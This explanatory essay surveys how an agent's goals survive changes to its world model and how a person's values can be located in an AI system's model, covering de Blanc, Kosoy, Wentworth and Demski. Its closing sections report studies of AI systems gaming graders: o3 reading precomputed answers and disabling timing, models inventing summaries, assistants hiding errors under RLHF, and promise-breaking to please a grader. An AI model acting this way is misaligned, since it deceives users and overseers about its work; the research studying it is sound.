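Under Kosoy's restriction, a reward could depend on whether a plant is wet, because the robot can see that in both halves of the room. It could not depend on whether the owner minds a wet cactus unless the robot had some way to find out. The network in the experiment did not have this restriction and treated an unfamiliar plant like the closest familiar one.

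To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models on the monitored side. The models gave similar rewards for familiar plants but different rewards for new ones. The robot then learned a policy by repeatedly drawing ten of the models and planning for the one that gave the lowest reward. The original robot had watered one new type of plant about four times per episode, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.81 to 8.02. The cautious robot watered that plant about a fifth as often, and it watered ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often than the original. This caution depends on differences between the models, so if all 500 had made the same mistake about cacti, the robot would have watered them.

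## What becomes of a goal when the agent replaces its model of the world?

Kosoy's instrumental rewards still apply after any change of theory, because the tables that define them list only actions and observations, which stay the same whatever the agent believes. A goal about hidden objects can become undefined, because a designer may specify it in terms of objects in the agent's current model, and the agent may later adopt a better model that doesn't contain them.

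De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The movement of atoms determines temperature, so a programmer can easily write the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent can't plan until it has some way to score the states of the new model.

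### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's solution applies to models with a finite number $n$ of hidden states. In each step, the model receives an action $x$, moves to a new state and returns an observation. Column $j$ of the matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state if the agent takes action $x$ in state $j$, and column $j$ of the matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of the observations in state $j$.

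Let $T_0^x$ and $A_0$ describe the old model, and $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ the new one. The designer has written a utility function $U_0$ for the old states. The agent needs a map $\phi$ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states. The utility of new state $j$ is then

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i U_0(i)\, \phi_{ij}$$

De Blanc wanted $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, $\phi$ should match each state with its counterpart, and if their structures are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so.

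He therefore added a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones, and asked that each model be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of action $x$ in the new model, the agent translates its state into the old model with $\phi$, applies $T_0^x$, and translates the result back with $\psi$. The product $\psi T_0^x \phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations.

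The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures closeness. It compares a true distribution $P$ with an approximation $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

If an outcome is certain under $P$ and $Q$ gives it a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.69. It is zero if $Q$ also makes the outcome certain and infinite if $Q$ rules it out. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent chooses the two maps that minimise

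$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows his description in words.)

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested the criterion on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it in place. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

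He thought that the agent should most plausibly still go to the right end. With some stretching, one might argue for the cell next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected. The best map his program found gives the first answer:

| New cell | Corresponding old cells | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 |
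| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 |

The goal stays at the right end because of what the agent observes. From new cell 5 the agent always sees the right end, and cell 4 is the only old cell with that view. The penalty for this column of $A_1$ is therefore $-\ln \phi_{45}$, which is zero only if $\phi$ matches new cell 5 with old cell 4 for certain. Matching new cell 4 with old cell 4 would give an infinite penalty, because the agent sees neither end from new cell 4.

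The middle cell of the new corridor has no counterpart in the old one. It is two steps from each end, while each inner cell of the old corridor is one step from one end and two from the other, so the map divides the middle cell almost equally between the two inner cells. As a result, the old model simulates it badly. If the agent steps left from the middle, it should arrive in new cell 2, but the old model, with states translated into it and back, gives this a probability of about 0.35 and gives the left end about 0.51.

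De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the old cells, which return to themselves with probability at least 0.85, but the new middle cell does so with probability only 0.28.

This loss didn't matter for a goal at the end of the corridor, but it would for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 2, new cell 2 would be worth 1 and the middle cell 0.503, so the agent would slightly prefer the middle cell to an even chance of new cell 2 or a worthless cell. The 0.503 measures how far the middle cell resembles old cell 2, but the formula treats this resemblance as if it were a probability, even though the agent knows where it is.

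The program searched by hill climbing, starting from random maps and keeping small changes that improved the total. It found several local optima, maps that no small change improves although better ones may exist. The table shows the best of ten runs. An agent that stopped at a worse map could end up with a different goal.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't computationally tractable for large models. The two maps in the corridor example needed only 40 probabilities in total. A model with 100 two-valued variables has about $10^{30}$ states, so one map between two such models would need about $10^{60}$ probabilities. He left to others the problems of continuous models, steps of different lengths, and changes to the agent's sensors or motors.

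Structure may also be insufficient to match states correctly. Suppose a sealed box holds either a diamond or a picture of one, and nothing the agent does can change or reveal its contents. Both states then have the same observations and the same transitions. A map that swaps the diamond with the picture scores as well as one that matches them correctly, so the criterion can't rule out transferring the diamond's value to the picture.

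### Scoring every program in advance

De Blanc expected that in practice the programmer would specify utility for one understandable model, and software would translate it to all the others before anyone turned the agent on. Mennen's utility function needs no translation because it is defined for all of the agent's models by construction. The agent's mixture contains simulations of classical atoms, quantum fields and physics nobody has thought of, and $U$ assigns a utility to each, so no discovery can leave the goal undefined if the world is computable.

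The difficulty is then writing $U$. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, notes that AIXI's complete description of a world is a Turing machine and a list of actions and observations, while people's goals concern things like money, flight patterns and flourishing humans. He calls the problem of finding such things in the machine ontology identification.

To separate this problem from the difficulty of defining human values, Soares uses a goal that seems objective, the amount of diamond in the world. An agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the corresponding design problem: write a formula for an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large but finite computer.

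Yudkowsky distinguishes two obstacles in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. People may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, because quarks may be made of unknown particles. Even if they do know, they may not know how a given program represents diamonds.

A successful program might not represent the agent's surroundings directly. In Yudkowsky's extreme example, a program predicts the agent's percepts by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has a motive to predict them. To calculate the amount of diamond in the agent's surroundings, the utility function $U$ would have to find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and locate its concept of a diamond. Even then, $U$ could get the answer only if the civilisation had already worked it out.

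If a designer gave every program that $U$ can't interpret the same default utility, whatever the agent does, those programs would have no influence on the agent's choices. Suppose that, after years of evidence, the programs $U$ can interpret have a total probability of one in a billion. The agent would choose the action that makes the most diamond in those programs and ignore its effects in all the others. Yudkowsky observes that giving a class of universes a constant utility leads to exactly the same behaviour as giving it a probability of zero.

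### A world made of classical atoms

$U$ becomes easy to write if the designer restricts the hypotheses to worlds with a known structure. Yudkowsky imagines a variant of AIXI, AIXI-atomic, that considers only simulations of classical atoms. Each simulated atom has a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. $U$ counts the type 6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type 6 atoms. To avoid other problems, Yudkowsky supposes that the agent runs on an indestructible computer and knows how to work out what its webcam would show in each simulated world.

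Suppose this agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. An ordinary world of classical atoms wouldn't produce them, but a computer made of classical atoms could simulate quantum physics and use the simulation to control the webcam. Yudkowsky expects the agent's simplest available hypothesis to be that such a computer exists. The agent would then try to make diamond in the world outside this imaginary computer, and the carbon around us wouldn't count. He says it isn't obvious what actions this would lead to.

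A sensible agent that learned about protons would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding and says no candidate formula for it exists. De Blanc's criterion is arguably a candidate for very small models, but Soares considers the criterion preliminary and the problem open.

A practical agent's utility function would probably fail long before the agent found a new theory of matter. The agent would model an aeroplane in terms of wings when it thinks about flight and in terms of atoms when it thinks about chemistry. Once it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a utility function written for the old representation would fail.

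Yudkowsky suggests looking for a set of hypotheses between these extremes that could describe any computable sequence of percepts in a language people can read. His example is dynamic Bayesian networks, which Hibbard also recommended. They represent causes explicitly, so $U$ could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. $U$ could also search for a structure that fits a description of carbon, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. But the best network might still simulate some other, unreadable program, as the classical atoms did.

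### One loose model that never changes

Kosoy has proposed another compromise, in which the agent permanently keeps one loose model, which she calls the ontological model, and learns everything else as a refinement of it. This model has its own states, a starting state and a reward $r$ for each state. For each state and action, it allows a set of probability distributions over what happens next, where an ordinary model would give only one.

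Each hypothesis has its own states, which may be as detailed as necessary, and must come with a map $\iota$ from those states to the states of the loose model. The map must take the hypothesis's starting state to the loose model's starting state. It must also translate the hypothesis's prediction for any action into a distribution the loose model allows. The reward in state $s$ of any hypothesis is then $r(\iota(s))$.

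In the corridor, the loose model could have two states, "end" and "elsewhere", with a reward of 1 for "end". Its rules could be:

- The agent sees the right wall if and only if it is at the end.
- At the end, a step right changes nothing and a step left leads elsewhere.
- Elsewhere, a step left leads elsewhere, and a step right may lead to either state with any probability.

The four-cell and five-cell hypotheses each map their last cell to "end" and their other cells to "elsewhere". The agent's prior includes both from the beginning, along with hypotheses in which the corridor has a thousand cells. When the agent discovers the fifth cell, the probabilities of the hypotheses change, but the goal doesn't. Similarly, the designer of de Blanc's agent could write a loose model in which regions have temperatures and heat flows from hot to cold at some unspecified rate. Classical and quantum physics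 could both refine this model.

The drawback is that every hypothesis must fit the loose model. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step left from the end sometimes fails. The rules forbid this, so no hypothesis in the prior predicts it, and the first slip refutes them all. Kosoy suggests that the loose model should leave open what the agent might observe. The designer could allow the agent to see a wall from other positions too. After a slip, however, the agent would make a small version of AIXI-atomic's mistake. Since a step left always works under its rules, it would conclude that it had left the end and that the wall was an illusion.

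A designer can avoid such mistakes by loosening the rules further, but the rules also tie the states to the world. If they allowed everything, a hypothesis could label any cell "end". Two hypotheses could then differ only in their maps, and their prior weights would determine where the agent went, as they did for the two islands. Kosoy leaves open what one can prove about learning when hypotheses are observationally indistinguishable. She also thinks the loose model behind human preferences is highly complex, and doesn't think anyone could write it out.

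### Valuing computations instead of objects

Kosoy and Appel had already criticised such maps in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. If a hypothesis contains a map to paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add a law that the strength of electromagnetism doubles when all the paperclips are red. In a theory about fields and particles alone, the same law would be extremely long, because it would have to describe a paperclip first. The map therefore makes absurd hypotheses too probable.

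Their alternative assigns value to computations. Each hypothesis has its own physical states and beliefs about how those states depend on the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the physical world carries out. Roughly, the world carries out a computation if some physical fact depends on its result. For example, when a working calculator multiplies 7 by 9, its display depends on the answer. Hypotheses about atoms and hypotheses about quantum fields can be compared without a map between their objects, because the list of possible computations is the same for both.

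To define a diamond maximiser, the designer chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the world carries out the computation that simulates this history under the theory. Kosoy and Appel left open how to handle a theory that involves chance. An approximately correct theory raises another question, because the world may not carry out exactly the computation that the theory describes. It also seems that a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of diamonds would satisfy the agent as well as real ones would, which the designer might not accept.

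The original theory required that carrying out more computations never make things worse for the agent, so the destruction of everything that mattered had to be the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel found this odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction with a new bridge transform. The old transform always allows for the possibility that the world carries out every computation, while Ogren's starts from the possibilities that commit the world to carrying out the fewest. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren's definitions cover only finite sets of computations and physical states.

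### Choices that no map can settle

All these methods assume that the old goal has a correct translation into the new model. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky argues that translating a goal also involves a value judgement. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered kinetic energy. They could conclude that warmth doesn't really exist and stop caring about it, or they could value the kinetic energy as they had valued warmth. Both responses are consistent. He recommends the second as a default, so that learning what something consists of doesn't by itself change how much it matters.

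The default is harder to apply when one old concept splits into several new ones. If the same people had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, physics alone wouldn't tell them whether to keep valuing it. A diamond maximiser that discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter once we describe a person as a combination of mental abilities, some of which chimpanzees have.

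The agent could ask its programmers, but it would need to find them in its new model. If it had defined programmers as objects made of carbon atoms, it would have the same problem again. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article on ontology identification replied that an agent would probably have learned what a programmer is from its perceptions. It could use the same method after its model of physics changed, or its concept might adjust automatically. The commenter thought the diamond example made the problem look harder than it is, because it encourages people to write a model of the world by hand. This answer assumes that the agent has learned the intended concept, and Demski's bridge-building classifier might not learn it.

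Demski questions whether a goal needs a basic model. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he describes a theory by Jeffrey and Bolker in which an agent assigns values directly to events, such as "the room is warm", rather than to complete descriptions of the world. The agent infers both tables and quarks from experience, so neither is more basic than the other. The main requirement is that an event's value equal the probability-weighted average of the values of the more specific events it covers.

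Suppose a warm room is worth 0.8, and the agent learns that a warm room can be in one of two equally likely microscopic conditions. Each could be worth 0.8, or one could be worth 1 and the other 0.6. The requirement allows both assignments, so it keeps the agent consistent but doesn't determine how the agent should extend its values. Kosoy, in a review of Demski's essay, agrees that the problem is real but says the theory contains only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would need a language for describing events and a rule for changing their values as evidence comes in.

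In one case the translation is exact. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes each course of events by a list of numerical features and examines whether a single matrix can convert the new features into the old ones. If it can, any goal that is a weighted sum of old features is also a weighted sum of new ones. For instance, if the old model tracked the temperature of a gas and the new one tracks the kinetic energy of every particle, the temperature is proportional to the average of those energies, so an agent that wants a higher temperature can keep pursuing exactly that goal. No such matrix exists if the new features leave out something the old goal depended on.

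*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) offers a different way to compare goals across models. It treats a goal's meaning as the order in which it ranks policies, so two representations mean the same if they rank all policies alike. This works for comparing an old model with a new one, because both describe policies in terms of the same actions and observations. In the corridor, always stepping right beats always stepping left under either model. But a more accurate model should sometimes change the ranking. If an agent wants its patient to live and discovers that the usual medicine is poisonous, it should rank the policy of giving that medicine last, although its goal has not changed.

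## How can a person's values be located in a model that the person did not write?

De Blanc's agent had to translate a goal from an old model into a new one, and it could inspect both. An AI system that serves a person plans with its own model, but the person's goals refer to things in the person's model of the world, which nobody can read directly.

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) asks what, if anything, in the environment or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model. A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers but never observes directly, such as a friend's happiness. To the person, these variables seem to point to real things.

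### Values about things nobody observes

Wentworth represents the person as an ideal Bayesian agent. Its world model is a network of variables $X$ connected by cause and effect, and it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(X) \mid do(a)\,]$$

Here $do(a)$ means that the agent sets its action to $a$, and the probabilities come from the agent's own model. Most of the variables in $X$ are latent. For example, a person infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches their eyes. The utility function $u$ depends on the trees and people, not on the light.

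The formula doesn't require the agent to ever learn its utility. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch his name on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. He would care whether the name was really there, but if the engraver left it off, he might never find out.

A latent variable may also correspond to nothing real. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do for this person.

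If the system plans with the person's model, it will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong. If it plans with its own model, the variables in the person's utility function may not exist there. Mennen's $U(q, a_1..a_m)$ avoids both problems only because its definition presupposes that somebody has already assigned a value to every program.

### Deciding without computing utility

A person who cares about everyone on Earth can't calculate how everyone is doing. To explain how such a person can still make decisions, Wentworth compares the mind to a lazy program, which computes a value only when something needs it. A programmer can define an infinite list of even numbers with one short rule, and the computer works out the 500th entry only on request. Similarly, a person's general knowledge of cities and people implies that Mumbai has residents, even if the person has never thought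 about any particular one.

Likewise, a person can use a utility function without computing all of it. Suppose $u$ adds up the happiness of 8 billion people, and someone is deciding whether to bring a sick friend soup or a book. The soup would raise the friend's happiness by 0.3 and the book by 0.2. The other terms are the same for both choices, so the person needs to compare only these two numbers. Wentworth adds that most actions have no predictable effect on most of the world.

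This helps with Wyeth's distant villagers, since a utility function defined over the variables that a lazy model can generate could include them before anyone visits. But how much computation a lazy model avoids depends on the form of the utility function. If $u$ were the happiness of the least happy person alive, the choice between soup and a book would depend on whether the friend was that person.

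A person's choices depend only on differences in utility between their options, so their behaviour can reveal only those differences. If someone's choices never affect a certain stranger, they will act the same way whether or not they value the stranger's happiness, and an observer with a complete record of their behaviour couldn't tell whether they do.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adds what it calls the value generalization problem. A person can communicate only some of their values, so an AI system has to predict the rest. Values seem to depend heavily on context, which makes them harder to predict than if they all followed from a few principles. The problem gets worse as the system becomes more capable. A system that only books flights needs to know little about its user's values, but one that could redesign a city would affect many things the user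 has never thought to mention.

### Ratings measure what people can see

An AI system could show a person pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. In Wentworth's example, one of these worlds has a genocide in a remote country that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar world without a genocide. In other worlds, the pictures include news coverage of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system may conclude that the person mainly wants to keep mass killings out of the news.

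The definitions in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* help to locate the error. A person's ontology there is a function $\lambda$ that gives the extent to which each feature $\omega$ is present in a course of events $\xi$. A separate list $R$ records how much the person likes each feature. The value of the events is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda(\xi)(\omega)\, R(\omega)$$

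Suppose a person assigns −1 to each killing, and 100 people are killed but the news reports only two of the killings. The person's value for this outcome is −100. A system that learned the correct weight of −1 but attached it to reported killings would calculate −2. Its mistake is in $\lambda$, not $R$. This is why Wentworth says the conceptual difficulty lies in the pointers, not the values.

Developers already train AI systems on ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses people's choices between samples of a system's behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what it optimises when people see only part of that behaviour. Let $s$ be what happened, $o(s)$ what the evaluator saw of it, and $G(s)$ its true value to the evaluator. Seeing $o(s)$, the evaluator gives a probability $B(s' \mid o(s))$ to each course of events $s'$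 that might have happened. Their choices then depend on

$$G_{obs}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest average $G_{obs}$, whatever its average $G$.

One example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure damages the computer and is worth −8, and doing nothing is worth 0. When the log is empty, the user thinks the assistant probably did nothing but sees a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so the user values an empty log at −0.8.

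| Policy | Average true value | How good it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.8 |
| Install and show any errors | −1 | −1 |
| Install and hide any errors | −1 | 2.6 |

Training on this user's choices favours the assistant that hides its errors, although the user would be better off if the assistant did nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training produces a policy worse than the best one, the policy makes its results look better than they are, gives up some benefit to the user to make a good impression, or both. For example, an assistant might fill the log with needless detail to reassure the user.

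The gap closes if the evaluator knows the system's policy exactly and reasons perfectly. A user who knew that the assistant hid its errors would take an empty log as evidence of failure. A designer could also build a correct account of the evaluator's beliefs into the training. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons then sometimes determine $G$ up to an additive constant. In other cases, the comparisons leave an ambiguity that can allow arbitrarily large losses.

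Wentworth considers asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. People would then need accurate world models to predict the consequences, and the actions would have to make sense in those models. A premodern farmer, for instance, could not have ranked a proposal for genetic engineering.

### Five problems under one name

Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) separates several problems that readers of Wentworth's essay were discussing. These problems all matter because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a good approximation to a goal often stops being good once somebody optimises for the approximation.

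| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | How do a person's values apply to options too complex for the person to judge? |
| Compressed pointers | How can a short specification direct a system towards values it has yet to learn? |
| Identifiability | Can any amount of evidence single out the right values? |
| Ontology mismatch | How can a system serve values expressed in concepts it doesn't use? |
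| Wireheading and manipulation | How can a system that is still learning people's values avoid changing them to suit itself? |

Demski thinks Wentworth's essay mainly concerns ontology mismatch, with some discussion of amplified values.

Stuart Armstrong showed that a person's behavior alone doesn't identify their values. Someone who always picks the best option according to a utility function $u$ behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option according to $-u$. The two descriptions are about equally simple, so a preference for simple explanations can't rule out the wrong one. Since people often do work out what others want, Armstrong concludes that they must rely on prior assumptions about each other, which an AI system would need too.

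Proposals for amplified values try to define what people would conclude with more help. In one of them, debate, AI systems argue before a human judge, who may then notice flaws they would have missed alone. Wentworth objected in a comment that people never evaluate their values, even imprecisely, and only compare actions whose effects differ in simple ways. Amplification would then have to help them compare actions whose effects differ in more complicated ways.

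Demski illustrates ontology mismatch with depression. People usually talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. Suppose an AI system models all the symptoms in detail but has no variable for depression. A person who can't follow that model wants to be rid of depression. The system should not aim to convince the person that the depression is gone. It also shouldn't fall back on the person's cruder model, because the treatment would be worse.

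Demski suggests that an AI system should maximise a person's values using models that the person believes track the things they care about. For example, someone with their own concept of depression might still trust a psychiatrist with a celebrated new theory over their own judgement. The person must expect the system's estimates to match the real condition, because a system that only had to match the person's own estimates could succeed by fooling them. But people can also be wrong about which experts to trust, and this criterion does not correct that.

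He also reworks the example of the ghosts. If someone merely hopes that ghosts are happy, learning that there are none causes little trouble. But suppose a person bases honesty, diligence and loyalty to family on the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts. On learning the truth, they might keep these values without the ghosts, give up everything the ghosts had justified, or keep some values and drop others. They wouldn't trust their first reaction, so a system could predict that reaction perfectly and still be unable to determine what to do.

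One commenter replied that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect their family. The mismatch is therefore more serious if a better model discards more of the concepts behind people's values. Demski is concerned that a better model might also describe people and happiness in unfamiliar terms.

### Sharing the person's prior

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Demski argued against imposing a general rule for translating between models. He proposed that the AI system use the person's prior as well as their utility function. Otherwise, a system with exactly the right utility function could still make plans that the person had good reason to distrust, for example because it believed that the moon is made of blue cheese.

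He argued that this loses no accuracy if the person trusts the system's model. Suppose the person thinks the model's forecasts are equally likely to be right 99% of the time or half the time. After ten correct forecasts, the odds are $0.99^{10}$ to $0.5^{10}$, or about 926 to 1, in favour of the 99% rate. A system that started from the person's prior and saw the same ten forecasts would reach the same odds and rely on the model too.

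One objection to using a human prior is that human beliefs are often irrational. Demski received strong criticism on this point for an earlier version of the idea. He answered that he meant the prior people would endorse on reflection, not one a machine could extract from their behaviour or brains. People have often had to revise their concepts when something they valued turned out not to exist. The system should learn how people think such revisions ought to go, which may differ from how they usually go. This answers the objection, but it replaces the problem of finding a person's values with that of finding their standards for good reasoning, which their behaviour doesn't determine either.

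In a review of Wentworth's essay, Vanessa Kosoy described the problem as very similar to de Blanc's, except that the translation is between a user and an AI system rather than between one agent's successive models. She thought Wentworth's account overlooks that the user is still learning. In her view, a person either has no single fixed world model or has one that is best regarded as a prior over many possible worlds. This makes it less puzzling that values refer to a wrong model, because the prior can already include better ones. But the utility function then has to apply to every hypothesis in the prior, and she proposes a loose ontological model to make this possible.

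Kosoy agrees with Demski that the system should share the user's prior. But to infer the user's values and prior, the system must assume that the user acts almost optimally by that prior, so it is unclear how the system could do better. Kosoy answers that even with the same prior, the system can have different inputs and outputs, including access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses.

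### A translation that can report failure

Wentworth replied that a general method for finding correspondences between models probably exists, if the method is allowed to report an error when it finds none. "Tree" describes a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern. A good method would therefore find a match for "tree" and report an error for "ghost". If it returned the nearest available thing for "ghost", the system would confidently pursue that thing. Wentworth expects errors to be rare if different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, a hypothesis that researchers can test on trained models.

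De Blanc's criterion always returns the best map it can find, so it never reports failure. A designer could make it report an error whenever a state was unlikely to return to itself after translation into the other model and back, as with the middle cell of the longer corridor. But a map that swaps a diamond in a sealed box with a picture of one returns each state to itself perfectly, so the method would report no error and still get the answer wrong. Wentworth's method would also have to avoid this kind of mistake.

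Wentworth agreed with Demski that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors. For example, a person who learns that there are no ghosts would still have to work out what they value now. The two therefore disagree mainly about how often a system would need help with this.

### Can ordinary language do the pointing?

Another commenter on Wentworth's essay doubted that there was much of a problem. The commenter argued that an advanced AI system will probably understand very well what people mean by their words, and even what wiser versions of them would want the words to mean. A designer could then find the variable that corresponds to happiness by describing happiness in English.

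Wentworth replied that understanding isn't enough. Suppose developers train a system to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. Even if the system has an exact model of what the person wants, it could supply a design with side effects the person is unlikely to notice until after pressing the button.

The commenter answered that this is a different problem. In the commenter's example, a person and an alien talk until they agree on what human happiness is, although the alien doesn't care about it. The concept has been found, but the alien still has to be motivated. Wentworth accepted that a complete solution involves more than pointers, but he argued that choosing the signal is part of the pointers problem. If the alien obeys commands, the command must mention everything the alien wouldn't guess.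 If it learns from rewards, the rewards must distinguish happiness from everything that resembles it.

A third participant doubted that using the same words means having the same concepts. A system's concept of a fusion generator might capture the most efficient way to produce fusion but leave out the safety requirements that a person takes for granted. Physicists have likewise used the word "gravity" for quite different things in successive theories.

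The success of language models strengthened the first commenter's argument. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, discussed whether researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should now think that aligning AI with human values is easier than they had expected. These researchers had long warned that human values are complex, but GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. A commenter there summed up one side of the debate with a very short specification of human values, a program that asks GPT what is good.

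The summary also included the opposing reply that such a program wouldn't make another system care about the answers. Other participants noted that the program would report what people say when asked, which may differ from what they would conclude after long, careful deliberation. Research on value alignment often fails to distinguish the two. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a substitute.

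### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Tests from late 2026 show that the best systems can recognise unstated problems. *EnigmaForge* (2026) hides a question in a story and checks whether a model gets every fact right and takes the required action. Without being told the question, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1% of the time, at least as often as it did overall. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded only 22.0% of the time, although it ranked second at recovering the facts. Three models scored below 5%. Small factual errors may account for part of the gap, since one wrong fact counted as a failure.

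Smaller models do worse at inferring goals. *Do You Even Know What I Want* (2026) tested open-weight models on planning problems in which the user leaves out some of their goals. Across five types of problem, the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 identified 30% to 49% of the hidden goals. Part of the pointers problem may therefore shrink as models improve, at least when the hidden goals are ordinary.

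Better understanding won't help if the system doesn't act on it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write fast code. Instead, the model wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already calculated, and it disabled part of the timing. When METR then asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 said no in all ten trials.

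On another task, METR added instructions to the prompt and ran o3 20 times with each version. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a MIRI survey, reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| An instruction to stick to the intended methods | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
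| A note that the code will help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, a difference of 15 percentage points is only three runs, so the table doesn't show that asking for the intended method made things worse. But o3 planned to cheat in most runs whatever the instruction said.

Instructions helped more in other experiments. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models eight kinds of task with a loophole. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty and the scoring code checked only the format of the answers. Some models invented a summary of the empty file. Telling models not to exploit specific features of a task substantially reduced cheating but did not end it. In four pairs of models, reinforcement learning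 on reasoning tasks raised the rate of cheating by 32% to 170%, although it presumably didn't make the models worse at understanding the instructions.

The most direct test puts a model in a situation where two possible targets call for different actions. A system that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these targets by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

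| Snapshot from o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later model followed the grader in both cases, sometimes while acknowledging the conflict in its written reasoning. It had a concept of what its developers wanted, but that concept influenced its choice much less. Demski feared this outcome for his bridge-building classifier, which might learn the labelling process instead of the bridge. Both snapshots come from a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also needs the documents to refer to concepts the model already has. Højmark and colleagues expected any capable model to represent its user, developer and grader, so they relied on ordinary language to refer to them.

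Misunderstanding still explains some failures. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating sometimes broke the rules of a task. When asked afterwards, the models often described the forbidden action as allowed, and the institute says some may have genuinely misunderstood. METR also found tasks on which o3 reliably said its cheating matched the user's intention. These answers alone don't show whether a model had the wrong concept, or had the right one but it had little influence on the model's actions.

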